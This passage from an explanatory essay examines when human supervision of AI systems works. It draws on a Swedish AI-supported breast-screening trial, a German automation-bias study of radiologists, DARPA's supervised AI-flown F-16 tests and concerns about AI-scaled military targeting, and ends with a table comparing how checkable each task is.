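Shereshevsky also warns that AI could make total destruction far greater even if every target passes a careful legal review. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often left lawful targets alone because they lacked the staff to find them all. He compares a human team that identifies 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, about 180 times as many. One response he mentions is stricter limits on civilian harm for AI-assisted strikes. He presents the concern as theory, not as an experimental finding.

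### Where supervision has worked

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on human supervision, because doctors have tested it on real patients. In a Swedish trial that Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, researchers randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each X-ray. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read it and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists made the final decision in both groups. AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard screening, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

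Radiologists showed automation bias in a 2023 German experiment. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced readers classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

The two results are compatible because a supervisor who often misses the AI's mistakes can still be part of a better system, if the mistakes are rare enough and the AI finds things that people miss. The Swedish researchers learned this by comparing the whole arrangement with the one it replaced. They could not have learned it by multiplying the software's error rate by the radiologists'.

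Supervision has also had encouraging results on faster tasks, though fewer. In 2022 and 2023 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, let neural networks fly a modified F-16 on 21 flights, some in mock combat against a crewed fighter. Safety pilots on board could switch the networks off, and DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights. The team changed the software repeatedly between flights. Even if it had stayed the same, 21 flights without an intervention would show only that pilots need to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven. The trial shows that supervised flight tests of such software are possible, but it doesn't show that a pilot would catch a rare failure in time.

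Bye expects oversight to be easier in maintenance than in live operation, because engineers have time to think. The table extends this comparison to the main uses discussed so far.

| Task | Time to check | Evidence besides the model's answer | Way back from an error | Can the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting weld radiographs | hours or days | the film | inspect the weld again before use | yes, if people also recheck enough cleared films |
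| Tuning plant settings | automatic limits act at once | ordinary sensors | return to normal settings | yes |
| Driving on a fenced site | under a second for the monitor | laser scanner | stop | yes, at low speed |
| Diagnosing a reactor fault | minutes | plant instruments | shut down | only if conventional systems protect the plant without the diagnosis |
| Choosing fixed targets | whatever the commander allows | fresh images and other databases | none after the strike | yes with enough reviewers, no at a few seconds each |
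| Shooting down missiles | a minute or less | often very little | none | no |

Choosing fixed targets is the only task where commanders' decisions mainly determine whether monitors and supervisors can make up for an unreliable model. A building that has stood for ten years will usually still be there tomorrow, so an army can add reviewers or strike fewer targets. A ship's crew with a missile 40 seconds away can't do either, so the evidence for trusting the software has to exist before the ship sails.
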